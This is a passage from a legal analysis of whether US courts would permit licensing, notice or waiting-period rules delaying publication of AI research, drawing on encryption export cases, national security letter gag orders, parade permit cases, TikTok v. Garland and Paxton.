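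Voluntary review raises few First Amendment problems as long as officials do not back their requests with threats, because the author can still publish. It also depends on conditions that cryptography met. The field had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another and together published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had the expertise to evaluate them. Wallerstein doubted that other sciences offered the same conditions. AI research has many thousands of authors, so a similar arrangement would probably have to be limited to a small group of laboratories or a narrow class of findings.

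### A book and a diskette

During the 1990s the main legal dispute moved from papers to software. *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in 1996, arose from *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included source code, the text of a program as a programmer writes it. In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export the book. It told him in March that he did not. He then asked about a diskette containing the same source code. The department classified the diskette as a "defense article", which put it on the same list as tanks and military radar. Karn appealed twice within the department and lost in June 1995, so it took 15 months to settle whether the licensing rules applied.

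Karn sued, arguing that the diskette was pure speech and that the rule should face strict scrutiny. Judge Charles Richey assumed that the First Amendment protected the source code together with its comments, which are notes for human readers, but in a footnote he described source code by itself as merely a way to command a computer. He thought the government's reason for the rule mattered more than whether the diskette was speech. Officials wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages and did not object to any idea Karn was expressing, so Richey treated the rule as content-neutral, applied the *O'Brien* test and ruled for the government.

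Karn replied that people abroad could already get the code from the book and the internet. Richey refused to consider whether this made the rule pointless, because he regarded the dangers of encryption as a foreign policy question for the president. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because the *O'Brien* test allows a restriction on speech only as far as the government's interest requires, and a judge cannot apply that limit without asking whether the restriction achieves anything. Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort, since someone would have to type or scan it. For the code in Schneier's book, the export rule may have achieved only that delay.

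No appeals court ever upheld Richey's constitutional ruling. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without deciding the constitutional questions, because responsibility for non-military encryption had moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In a February 1999 order in *Karn v. United States Department of State*, a different trial judge at the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called for a hearing on whether the diskette and the printed code differed materially for someone trying to produce a working encryption program, a question Richey had thought unimportant.

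### A licence with no final deadline

Daniel Bernstein brought the fullest challenge to export licensing, and his case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, an encryption method that used a one-way hash function, which turns data into a code that is very hard to reverse. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this was absurd, and he wrote Snuffle partly to show how easily a programmer could build an encryption system from a hash function.

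Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish his encryption source code, a paper containing equations, and instructions in English. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), officials told him that he needed a licence for all three. They dropped the requirement for the paper only in June 1995, after he had sued. The Justice Department's lawyers had warned 17 years earlier that such licensing was unconstitutional.

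The Commerce Department took over export controls on non-military encryption in 1996. Under its rules, posting encryption software on a website counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners from getting it. Export law generally exempted published software, but not encryption software. The rules did not cover printed source code, although the government reserved the right to restrict printouts that were easy to scan. In August 1997 a trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint and barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein. Two weeks later she suspended her order while the government appealed, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts. The appeals court took another 20 months to rule.

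In May 1999 a panel upheld Patel's decision by 2 to 1. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code was different because it could directly control a computer. Fletcher pointed out that a computer cannot use source code until another program translates it into machine instructions. More broadly, she objected that speech does not lose its protection merely because it does something useful. She noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech.

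Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave no more specific guidance. Fletcher thought this was little better than no limit at all. She also cited evidence that people in the field had begun to censor themselves because they feared that publicly criticising the rules might hurt their future applications.

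The Ninth Circuit then tested the rules against the Freedman safeguards:

- **Time.** The Commerce Department had to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the president. The president had no deadline, so officials could make the 90-day limit meaningless by passing on a difficult case. If the department refused a licence, an internal appeal only had to finish "within a reasonable time".
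- **Court review.** The rules did not allow applicants to challenge a final decision in court, so this safeguard was missing entirely.
- **The burden of going to court.** *Freedman* required the censor to sue and prove its case. Supreme Court justices had since disagreed about whether this applied to every licensing system, and the panel did not need to settle the question because the rules had already failed on the other two points.

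A licensing system with a binding 90-day limit, clear grounds for refusal and quick court review would have avoided every defect that the panel identified. The panel did not say that 90 days was too long, although the Supreme Court's treatment of Chicago's film ordinance suggests that it might be a problem. The government never claimed that publishing Snuffle would cause the sort of immediate disaster that Justice Stewart had required to justify blocking publication in the Pentagon Papers case, so the panel did not have to consider the exception for urgent threats to national security.

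Fletcher declined to decide whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral, because she believed the *Freedman* safeguards applied either way. In 2002 the Supreme Court exempted content-neutral permit systems from those safeguards, so that part of her reasoning is now out of date. Such systems still need standards that limit officials' discretion. A government defending a similar rule today would argue, as the government did in *Karn*, that it was concerned only with what the code could do.

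Judge Thomas Nelson made a version of that argument in dissent. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but he thought most people wanted encryption code for what it did and would never read it, so exporting it was more like conduct than speech. He would have rejected the challenge to the rules as a whole but let Bernstein argue that they were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work. This approach would protect a researcher who won, but others would have to bring their own lawsuits, each of which could take a long time.

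On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never ruled on it. Rozenshtein (2024) observes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the panel's opinion has no legal force, though other courts have cited it widely. He also thinks that people exaggerate it when they summarize it as "code is speech". Fletcher herself wrote that much software is surely not expressive. Her opinion is still a useful guide to how a court might examine a licence for research.

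### What *Junger* settled

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department how the export rules applied. About three weeks later, officials told him that four of his five programs fell under the licensing rules. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but an electronic version would need a licence if it included the controlled software. Junger sued without applying for a licence.

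The trial judge in *Junger v. Daley* ruled that source code was too functional for First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Under the ruling, a court should consider what the code can do when it judges the government's reasons for regulating it, not when it decides whether the code is speech.

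Because no later order withdrew the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger*, it carries more legal weight than *Bernstein*, but it decided less, leaving open whether requiring a licence for encryption code was constitutional. Martin wrote that under intermediate scrutiny the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce that harm "in a direct and material way", a more demanding test than Richey's approach in *Karn*. But he also said that national security could sometimes outweigh the right to share code, and he did not apply the test to the export rules. The Commerce Department had changed those rules after the court heard argument, so the court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Junger could still challenge them.

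### Telling the government without waiting for it

The new rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2000, ended licensing for most published encryption source code. Programmers could post code publicly without waiting for approval, provided they did not charge a fee or royalty for products that others developed from it. They had to send the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time they published it. In 2021 the department removed this notice requirement for most published code, but kept it for "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has already published. Anyone who publishes such code must email the Commerce Department and the NSA, but does not need to wait for a reply.

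Notice of this kind burdens speech much less than a licence does. Karn spent 15 months finding out whether he needed a licence, while an author under the present rule can publish right after emailing the notice. The author chooses the publication date, and an official who dislikes the code cannot stop its release by refusing permission or failing to answer. The government would have to go to court to block publication, where it would face the heavy presumption against prior restraints. Notice still places some burden on authors, because it may make anonymous publication harder and some people may be reluctant to attract the NSA's attention.

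Notice on the day of publication is also less useful to the government than a waiting period. If the NSA learns about a new encryption method that day, it can study the method and start planning for messages that use it. That may be enough when the problem will last for years. Same-day notice is much less useful when a paper shows how to break a system already in use, because attackers can read the paper as soon as the government does. Protecting the system's users requires notice before publication and enough time to make repairs. If the law forces the author to wait for those repairs, the government must defend the rule as a delay on speech, however short the wait.

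## Gag orders in national security letters

No appeals court gave a lasting answer on whether the encryption licences were constitutional, but appeals courts have upheld another rule that imposes secrecy in advance. The FBI can forbid a phone or internet company from revealing that it has received a national security letter, which is a demand for customer records in a terrorism or spying investigation. The gag order restricts speech based on its subject, takes effect before the company has said anything and can last for years. The courts upheld it only after Congress had amended the law twice to answer judges' objections.

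### What the recipient may not say

A national security letter is a form of administrative subpoena, which the FBI can issue without asking a judge but needs a court to enforce (*In re National Security Letter*, 9th Cir. 2022). The FBI can use one to get a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the contents of messages. It made more than 40,000 such requests in 2005.

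To add a gag, the FBI director or another senior official, such as the head of a field office, must certify that disclosure may endanger national security, interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations, or endanger someone's life or safety. The company then may not tell anyone that the FBI has sought or obtained the records, except its lawyer, the people it needs to carry out the request, and anyone else the FBI approves. The same gag then covers anyone it tells.

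### John Doe's letter

In February 2004 the FBI used a national security letter to ask an internet provider about a single email address. At the time, the law barred every recipient from ever mentioning that they had received one, whether or not secrecy served any purpose. The provider and its president sued that April under the name John Doe, together with the American Civil Liberties Union. Victor Marrero, a federal trial judge in New York, ruled that the gag violated the First Amendment.

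While the government was appealing in 2006, Congress amended the law to add the certification requirement and let recipients challenge a gag in court. But the recipient had to bring the case, and if a top official certified that disclosure might endanger national security or diplomatic relations, the judge had to accept the certification unless the official had acted in bad faith. Marrero ruled against the amended law in 2007. By then the FBI had stopped asking Doe for the records but was still enforcing the gag.

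The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, then decided the case in *John Doe Inc., et al. v. Mukasey, et al* (2008). Judge Jon Newman saved much of the statute by reading it narrowly, with the government's agreement. Under this reading, the government had to persuade a judge that it had good reason to fear one of the four harms, and the harm had to relate to a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation. Newman required "some reasonable likelihood" of harm, but the harm did not have to be certain or imminent.

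A reasonable likelihood of harm is far easier to prove than the direct and immediate damage that Justice Stewart demanded in the Pentagon Papers case. Newman accepted the lower standard because the gag covered so little. He wrote that such proof would "virtually always" outweigh a company's interest in talking about something as limited as receiving a letter. The same argument would not justify suppressing a research paper, because a gag could cover everything the author had to say.

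Newman struck down the rule that made an official's certification conclusive. He wrote that accepting such a certification would "reduce strict scrutiny to no scrutiny" in nearly every case. The government had to tell the judge what harm it feared and show a substantial link between that harm and disclosure, although it could present the details in private.

The panel also held that the government, not the recipient, must start the court case, as the Freedman safeguards require. A company gains almost nothing by revealing that it received a letter, so few would pay for a lawsuit to win the right to do so. The government objected that it could not file tens of thousands of lawsuits, and said most recipients did not want to speak. Newman replied that it would need to sue only when a recipient objected, and perhaps three ever had. He suggested giving the recipient 10 days to object, the government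 30 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide.

Under that timetable, a company could have to stay silent for 100 days before a judge ruled, and longer in special circumstances. Many proposals for delaying publication of AI research would fit within that period. But the panel was considering gag orders on a single fact that few recipients wanted to reveal, while a researcher who has found a flaw in a widely used model may have urgent reasons to publish.

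### The 2015 repair

Congress adopted a similar procedure in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. A recipient can now challenge a gag by notifying the government, which must apply to a court within 30 days and give specific facts supporting its claim of harm. The Act requires judges to "rule expeditiously" but sets no deadline, and the gag stays in force until they rule.

The Act also required the Attorney General to create a procedure for ending gags. Under the rules adopted that November, the FBI must reconsider each gag three years after the investigation begins and again when it closes. The gag ends at those points unless the FBI finds that one of the legal grounds for secrecy still applies.

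The phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company CloudFlare challenged the new law in a case about five letters from 2011 to 2013. The trial judge upheld the law but found too little evidence to justify the gag on CREDO's two letters from 2013. The government dropped its appeal on those letters, so court review changed the outcome for two of the five.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in July 2017 and issued an amended opinion in May 2022. Judge Sandra Ikuta found that the gag was content-based because it bans speech about one topic, so she applied strict scrutiny. The companies did not dispute that national security was a compelling interest, but argued that the law silenced more speech than necessary, since a company with millions of customers could say it had received one letter without alerting any suspect. Ikuta answered that officials must consider each recipient separately,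 including how many customers it has, and cannot properly certify a gag when disclosure would be harmless.

The companies also objected that a gag could last indefinitely. Ikuta agreed that it must end once secrecy no longer serves national security, but she noted that the FBI's procedure doesn't require another review if the bureau keeps a gag in place when it closes an investigation. She relied on judges to order the government to justify the gag at regular intervals. A judge in Washington had required this every three years, and one in Maryland every 180 days. The FBI partly lifted the gag on CREDO's 2011 letter while the appeal was pending, but by then it had lasted more than four years, and CREDO was still not allowed to identify the account involved.

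A footnote may be the most important part of the opinion for AI research. The companies argued that a prior restraint must meet a higher standard than strict scrutiny, including proof that irreparable harm is highly likely. Ikuta called this "meritless". She pointed out that the Supreme Court had not set a test in its short unsigned opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, and that in *Nebraska Press* it had considered less restrictive alternatives, just as courts do under strict scrutiny. A government lawyer could cite the footnote to avoid Justice Stewart's standard in a case about research.

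Ikuta was right about the unsigned opinion, but she made the precedents sound weaker than they are. The Supreme Court said in 1971 that prior restraints face a heavy presumption against them, and in *Nebraska Press* it asked whether the order would work. Chief Judge Mary Murguia voted to uphold the gag law but wrote separately that she was treating it as a prior restraint and applying that presumption. She thought the law's standards and procedures overcame it.

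Ikuta doubted that the Freedman safeguards applied, but held that the law provided them anyway. She described the government's 30 days to go to court as "specified" and "brief", and did not think the court needed a fixed deadline of its own. A legislature that wanted to give an agency 30 days to decide whether to challenge a paper could rely on this passage, but it would still need to give the agency clear grounds for a challenge.

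### Twitter's transparency report

Twitter's dispute with the FBI looked more like a government review of a manuscript. In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a two-page draft report for its users that gave the number of national security letters and foreign intelligence surveillance orders Twitter had received in the second half of 2013. The FBI took more than five months to reply that some of the information was classified and that Twitter could not publish it.

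The 2015 Act let companies publish totals, but only in broad ranges that all start at zero. A company could report receiving between 0 and 99 demands in a year, for example, but could not say it had received none. Twitter wanted to give exact numbers or narrower ranges.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), Ninth Circuit judges applied strict scrutiny and ruled for the government. FBI officials had argued that exact figures would show terrorists and foreign spies which services the government was watching and which were safer to use. If Twitter could publish its figures, other companies would do the same, and adversaries could combine them. The judges said they were persuaded mainly by classified statements, which Twitter's lawyers could not read. One of the lawyers had passed a background investigation, but the government decided he did not need to know the information.

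The trial judge thought this kind of review closely resembled film censorship, but the Ninth Circuit held that the full Freedman safeguards were unnecessary because Twitter had learned about the demands through a confidential government process. It added that the company had received considerable procedural protection anyway. The Ninth Circuit ruled nearly nine years after Twitter submitted two pages to the FBI, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

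Without that exemption, the government would have struggled to defend the procedure. The agency took five months to review a private company's text and removed parts of it without first going to court. If Twitter had been a laboratory submitting its own research, this would have looked much like the system the Supreme Court rejected in *Freedman*.

### Deference to officials

The judges in the Twitter case took their approach to the government's evidence from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld the ban on material support for terrorist groups. Under that law, the Secretary of State designates a group only after finding that it is foreign, engages in terrorism and threatens American security. According to EBSCO's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help to a group such as the Kurdistan Workers'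 Party could free resources for violence.

Roberts wrote that courts should defer to the executive's assessment of facts about national security, but not to its reading of the First Amendment. Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations* notes that the Court deferred even without an extensive record of concrete evidence. But before deferring, Roberts explained at some length why he himself thought the ban was justified, according to the legal blog post *Humanitarian Law Project and deference to the political branches in foreign affairs* (2010).

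Cole (2013) argues that the decision retreated dramatically from the Court's earlier protection of speech and association. David Cole had represented the challengers, so he was not neutral, but his concern has some basis. The outcome of a case usually depends on how likely the harm is, so a judge who accepts the government's estimate has little left to examine. Three justices dissented, including Sonia Sotomayor, who had sat on the panel that decided Doe's case in 2008.

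Judicial deference would matter a great deal in a dispute over AI research. Officials could say that a paper would help foreign hackers, and a judge would be reluctant to second-guess them. The laboratory would be better able to respond than Twitter was, because it would know how its own method worked. But if the government's evidence were secret, the laboratory might never learn what it had to rebut.

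### Secrets that come from the government

A legislature could copy much of the gag law in a delay rule for research. The rule could require a senior official to make findings about a particular paper, give the government 30 days to go to court, and end the delay once the danger had passed. The gag's narrow scope would be harder to copy, because a gag covers a single event, while a paper on defeating AI safeguards may contain many ideas with legitimate uses.

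Researchers also differ from the recipients of these letters in how they learned the secret. A company knows about a letter only because the FBI sent it, so the gag leaves the company free to say everything it could have said before the letter arrived. A delay rule, by contrast, stops a researcher from publishing something she found herself.

The Supreme Court gave weight to this difference in *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), which concerned a Florida law on grand juries, the panels that decide whether to bring criminal charges. The Court held that Florida could not stop a witness from revealing his own testimony after the grand jury's term ended, because he had acquired the information on his own. It left in place a ban on revealing what another witness had said. Justice Antonin Scalia described such information as, in a way, "of the State's own creation".

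The Second Circuit gave the distinction less weight in Doe's case. The government argued that recipients learned the secret only by taking part in its investigation. Newman replied that Doe, unlike CIA employees who had agreed to keep secrets as part of their jobs, had taken part only because the FBI made it. His objection is strong, because if people lost normal protection just by receiving information from the government, officials could silence critics by telling them secrets they had never asked to hear.

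Even so, the distinction helps researchers. Under *Butterworth*, the government could not turn a laboratory's discovery into an official secret merely by confirming that it was correct. Delaying publication may also work less well than a gag order, because another research group may already be close to finding the same flaw, whereas the FBI and the company may be the only ones who know about a letter.

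Despite this distinction, the gag cases are still relevant to research. The Ninth Circuit relied on the source of the information when it discussed the Freedman safeguards, but not when it held that the law passed strict scrutiny. The government could therefore cite the strict scrutiny holding to defend a delay rule for independent research, as long as the rule also provided prompt court review.

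Some AI cases would fall between the two situations. Suppose a government agency tests an unreleased model, finds a serious flaw and tells the developer in confidence. A temporary ban on repeating the agency's report would resemble a gag on a national security letter. The case is less clear if the developer's engineers then reproduce the flaw in their own tests, because they did the work but might never have looked without the tip.

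The gag cases give the government its strongest support for keeping secret its own request to delay a paper. The fact that officials had asked would be a single piece of information from the government. A court following these cases could strike down the order to delay the paper and still forbid the laboratory to disclose the request.

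## Waiting periods that ignore subject matter

A gag on a national security letter forbids speech about one subject, so the Ninth Circuit required the government to satisfy strict scrutiny. A legislature could try for an easier test by writing a delay rule that mentions no subject. For example, it could require everyone who writes a scientific paper to wait 60 days between finishing the paper and publishing it. No official would read the paper or grant permission, and a paper on frogs would wait as long as a paper on explosives. If courts accepted the rule as content-neutral, it would face only intermediate scrutiny.

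Whether a court labels a law content-based or content-neutral often decides the case, because content-based laws generally face strict scrutiny and content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court majority reasoned that strict scrutiny is effective only if laws almost always fail it. The government has a realistic chance of winning under intermediate scrutiny.

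### The wording of a rule and the reason for it

Courts look first at the text of the rule. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona church with no building used roadside signs to tell people where it would meet. The town's code allowed signs with directions to an event to go up no more than 12 hours beforehand. Political signs could stay up for weeks before an election, and signs about ideas could stay up indefinitely. The town was not hostile to the church's beliefs, but Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, held that its motive did not matter. The code was content-based because it set different limits for different topics, so it had to pass strict scrutiny. All nine justices agreed that it was unconstitutional.

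Some lower courts read *Reed* to mean that a rule is content-based whenever an official must read the speech to apply it. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin, Texas, let businesses put digital signs on their own premises but did not let billboard companies digitise signs that advertised something elsewhere, so an inspector had to read a sign to know which rule applied. Justice Sotomayor wrote for the majority, with three justices dissenting, that a sign's words mattered only for locating what it advertised and that the city had singled out no topic. Under this approach, an official could check a research paper's date, or who paid for the computing, without making a delay rule content-based, but checking whether the paper discusses viruses is sorting by topic.

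Courts examine the government's reason for a law as well as its wording. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court restated the rule from *Reed* that a law with neutral wording is still content-based if the government cannot justify it "without reference to the content of the regulated speech", or if the government adopted it because it disagreed with the message.

The main difficulty for a 60-day hold on all scientific papers is the government's reason for it. If the government wants authors to wait because a few papers might teach readers to build a weapon, that reason depends on what those papers say. *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) makes the problem worse. Massachusetts had made it a crime to stand on a public sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance. Eleanor McCullen, who tried to talk with women on their way in, argued that the law targeted speech about abortion.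 Chief Justice Roberts disagreed, because whether she broke the law depended on where she stood, not on what she said. But he added that the law would not have been neutral if the state had been worried about how speech affected its listeners.

The government could answer that Roberts was talking about offended or uncomfortable listeners, while its own concern is what a criminal might do with a method weeks later. That difference is real, but the harm still depends on a reader learning something from the paper. If no paper taught anything dangerous, the government would have no reason to require a delay.

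Courts are more lenient towards neutral laws because such laws are less likely to remove particular ideas from public debate. A hold on all papers delays every idea equally, so a judge who cared most about that risk might treat the hold as neutral despite its purpose. The government would have a much stronger case if its reason for the hold didn't depend on any paper being dangerous.

### Permits for parks and parades

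City governments often have such a reason, because two rallies cannot use the same lawn at the same time. Chicago required a permit for park events of more than 50 people, and officials could refuse one only on thirteen listed grounds, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*. According to the Justice Department's brief in the case, also titled *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, the Park District had 14 days to decide and could extend that by up to 14 more by notifying the applicant in writing. If it refused a permit, it had to state its grounds and, where feasible, suggest how the applicant could fix the problem. The applicant then had seven days to appeal to the district's superintendent, and could later go to state court.

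A group that wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana received some permits but not others, and argued that Chicago had to provide the Freedman safeguards. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). According to a summary on *J385*, a University of Oregon course page on communication law, the main reason was that Maryland's film board had practised "subject-matter censorship", while Chicago was coordinating the use of its parks without regard to what people said there. The Park District therefore did not have to go to court each time it refused a permit, but it did need standards clear enough to guide its officials and to let a judge review their decisions.

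The reasoning behind this result fits research poorly, because Chicago needed time to prevent conflicts between events, and posting one paper on a website does not stop another from being posted there. A lawyer defending a research hold could still cite the result, since it allowed Chicago to keep speakers waiting for 28 days without filing a lawsuit.

Even the lighter requirements of *Thomas* can defeat a badly written rule. Loogootee, Indiana, passed a series of ordinances that made it harder to hold an annual Pride festival in its public square. One had given officials 45 days to decide on a permit, and the city later changed this to "a reasonable amount of time". In *Patoka Valley AIDS Community Action Group, Inc. v. City of Loogootee, Indiana*, a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana ruled on 31 August 2026 that this wording set no real deadline, because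 officials could keep putting off a decision. The ordinance also let the city refuse a permit without giving reasons and allowed an appeal only to the city council. The judge struck down the ordinances and ordered the city to allow the festival five days later. An AI law that required an agency to review models "promptly" would have the same defect.

A fixed deadline can still be too long. In 1989 Dearborn, Michigan, required groups to apply for a permit at least 30 days before any march on its streets or sidewalks. Anyone who marched without one risked 90 days in jail. In April 2002 about 200 people marched without a permit to protest against reported Israeli troop movements into the Jenin refugee camp, and the city prosecuted Imad Chammout, who had led the march at the start. He and an Arab-American civil rights group sued in January 2003, when war with Iraq was imminent and they wanted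 to march soon after it began. Kary Moss, director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, asked in its *ACLU, ADC Sue Dearborn Over Protest Rules* whether city workers should have to wait a month to protest if the city council planned to vote the next week on firing half of them.

In *American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee v. City of Dearborn* (2005), the Sixth Circuit struck down a 30-day notice requirement for marches, even though it found nothing content-based in the ordinance's wording. The court wrote that any notice period substantially inhibits speech, and then considered how much time the city needed. A former police chief said officers could usually plan for a march within two days. The serving chief said he needed 30 days but admitted that one day would do. The sergeant who organised special events needed one to two weeks, and said the rest of the 30 days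 was spent waiting for the city council, which met only twice a month. The court refused to accept the council's schedule as a justification for the delay.

Dearborn's records also weakened its case. The city had let at least twelve events go ahead on less than 30 days' notice, apparently without trouble, and had approved one protest march on two days' notice. It argued that these waivers made the rule flexible enough, but the judges answered that the ordinance did not mention waivers and that the city had no written standards for granting them.

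The First Circuit considered a similar rule in Augusta, Maine, which let the city manager shorten the 30 days for good cause. The ACLU's *Maine Civil Liberties Union Applauds Federal Court Decision* quotes the court as saying that in "time sensitive situations" the city must accommodate marches in much less than 30 days.

*McCullen* provides the general rule behind these decisions. Roberts accepted that the Massachusetts law was neutral, but the Court unanimously struck it down because the state had not seriously tried milder measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked clinic doors. The government must show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier". The Indiana judge quoted that sentence in the Loogootee case when he considered a ban on events within 240 feet of the fountain. The mayor explained that the city had drawn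 a circle large enough to reach the streets used by earlier events. The festival had taken place there three times without problems.

A government that wants to hold research for 60 days would likewise have to justify that number. It would need evidence of what officials or software companies do during those 60 days and why they cannot do it in 20. The parade cases may even be too favorable a comparison for the government, because a march needs public streets and police, and posting a paper on a university's website needs neither.

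### TikTok and its 270 days

The Supreme Court was more lenient toward the government in *TikTok*. The video platform had more than 170 million American users. Its parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China, where the law requires it to help with the government's intelligence work. In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which bars companies such as app stores and hosting services from distributing, maintaining or updating an app controlled by a foreign adversary. The Act names TikTok and lets the president designate other apps after a public process.

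The ban on an app takes effect 270 days after its designation, which for TikTok meant 19 January 2025. ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling the American business, if the president found that the sale ended Chinese control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified that there was a path to a sale, significant progress towards it and binding agreements in place.

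TikTok could keep showing videos until the 270-day deadline, whereas an author under a 60-day hold on publication has to stay silent from the start. The government did not dispute that a sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible, so the Act effectively banned the platform. The case therefore offers little guidance on how long a government may make someone wait to speak. It matters because the justices unanimously upheld the Act, and all but one treated it as content-neutral even though it affected the speech of 170 million people.

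In an unsigned opinion, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to a law about who may own a platform. Justice Sotomayor thought it clearly did. The Court found the law's wording content-neutral because the ban depended on foreign control of TikTok, not on the content of its videos. TikTok and its users could not escape the ban by changing what they said. The government's reason was also content-neutral, since it wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, including their locations and phone contacts. The justices also allowed Congress to single out TikTok by name, because few other companies collected so much data while under a foreign adversary's control.

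TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its data because China had better ways to spy. The Supreme Court replied that courts owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions when Congress has drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used TikTok in this way. The Court also gave Congress latitude to reject the milder measures TikTok had suggested, which were disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a security agreement the company had spent about two years negotiating with the government. It held that the existence of a milder option does not make a neutral law invalid unless the law is substantially broader than necessary. It distinguished *McCullen* because Massachusetts had ignored measures that already worked elsewhere.

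This deference would help a government defend a neutral delay rule for AI. Officials could rely on a well-supported forecast of harm without waiting for a disaster, and would not have to prove that their rule was the least restrictive available. They would still need a record of evidence. The government had spent years investigating TikTok and negotiating with it before Congress acted, and the justices based their decision on the public evidence, not on the classified material the government had filed.

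*TikTok* is less helpful on the reason for the rule. Chinese officials could exploit the platform's data whatever users posted, but the purpose of a hold on dangerous papers depends on what the papers contain.

The government's second reason for the Act, to stop China from secretly changing what Americans saw on TikTok, looks much more like a concern about content. The Court declined to decide which test applies when Congress has both neutral and content-based reasons, because it found that Congress would have passed the Act over data collection alone. A government that added a neutral reason to a research hold as an afterthought would have trouble proving that it would have imposed the hold for that reason alone.

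The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision, which it issued only a week after hearing argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch had serious doubts that the Act was content-neutral, but he voted to uphold it because he found the government's interest compelling and the remedy suitable. The appeals court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the Act, so the Supreme Court's easier test may not have changed the outcome.

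### Checking the age of readers

Five months later, in *Paxton*, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that openly depended on content and upheld it by 6 to 3. The Texas law required commercial websites to check that visitors were at least 18 if more than a third of a site's material was sexual and harmful to minors, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for violations. The trial judge had applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because parents could install filtering software instead.

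Justice Thomas, who had written the opinion in *Reed*, reasoned that children have no First Amendment right to see material that is obscene for them, so a state may keep it from them and check ages to do so. Adults have a right to see the material, but the check burdens that right only incidentally. In a passage quoted in Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Justices* (2025), he wrote that Texas could justify the law without reference to the "[protected]" content of the speech. The bracketed word matters because the law plainly referred to content that the First Amendment does not protect for children.

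This argument would be hard to extend to research. The Texas law was upheld because minors had no right to the material, and there is no established group of readers with no right to read a scientific paper. A government lawyer could argue that a 60-day hold keeps weapons instructions away from terrorists and burdens honest scientists only incidentally. But an age check takes an adult a few minutes, while a hold keeps every reader waiting for two months. An analysis from AEI, a Washington think tank, calls the Texas law's way around strict scrutiny "extremely limited", even for other laws on checking ages online.

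### A 60-day hold in three versions

Courts can treat the same waiting period differently depending on what it covers. A 60-day hold could apply to every AI paper, to every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing, or only to papers about AI's ability to help build biological weapons. In each case, the 60 days would start when the work is finished, and no official could shorten or extend them.

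A hold on every AI paper depends on subject matter even if it ignores whether a paper is dangerous, because AI is a topic. An author could avoid the hold by writing about chemistry, so a court following *Reed* would probably call the rule content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The government's best argument is that nobody judges the papers. The rule treats critics and supporters of AI companies alike, and authors who publish in journals often wait longer than 60 days anyway. Opponents would reply that authors choose whether to accept a journal's timetable, and that many researchers post their papers online first to avoid the wait.

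The rule is vulnerable because it delays so much harmless work. A paper on reading X-rays would wait two months because a different paper might help an attacker. The government would struggle to show that this is the least restrictive means. Extending the hold to all scientific papers would make the wording neutral, but it would also delay unrelated work, such as papers on frogs or glaciers, and would probably fail intermediate scrutiny for the same reason as Dearborn's ordinance. Sixty days is twice the notice period that the Sixth Circuit found too long for a march, and the government doesn't need to prepare for most papers.

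The hold on large models has the best chance of being upheld. It depends on the amount of computing used in training, which an official can check without reading the model's output. A developer cannot avoid the hold by changing the model's opinions, just as TikTok could not avoid the law it challenged by showing different videos. If releasing a model counts as speech, a court would probably start with intermediate scrutiny. The government would argue that its concern is what a model can do when run, such as breaking into computers, and that testers need time to find out.

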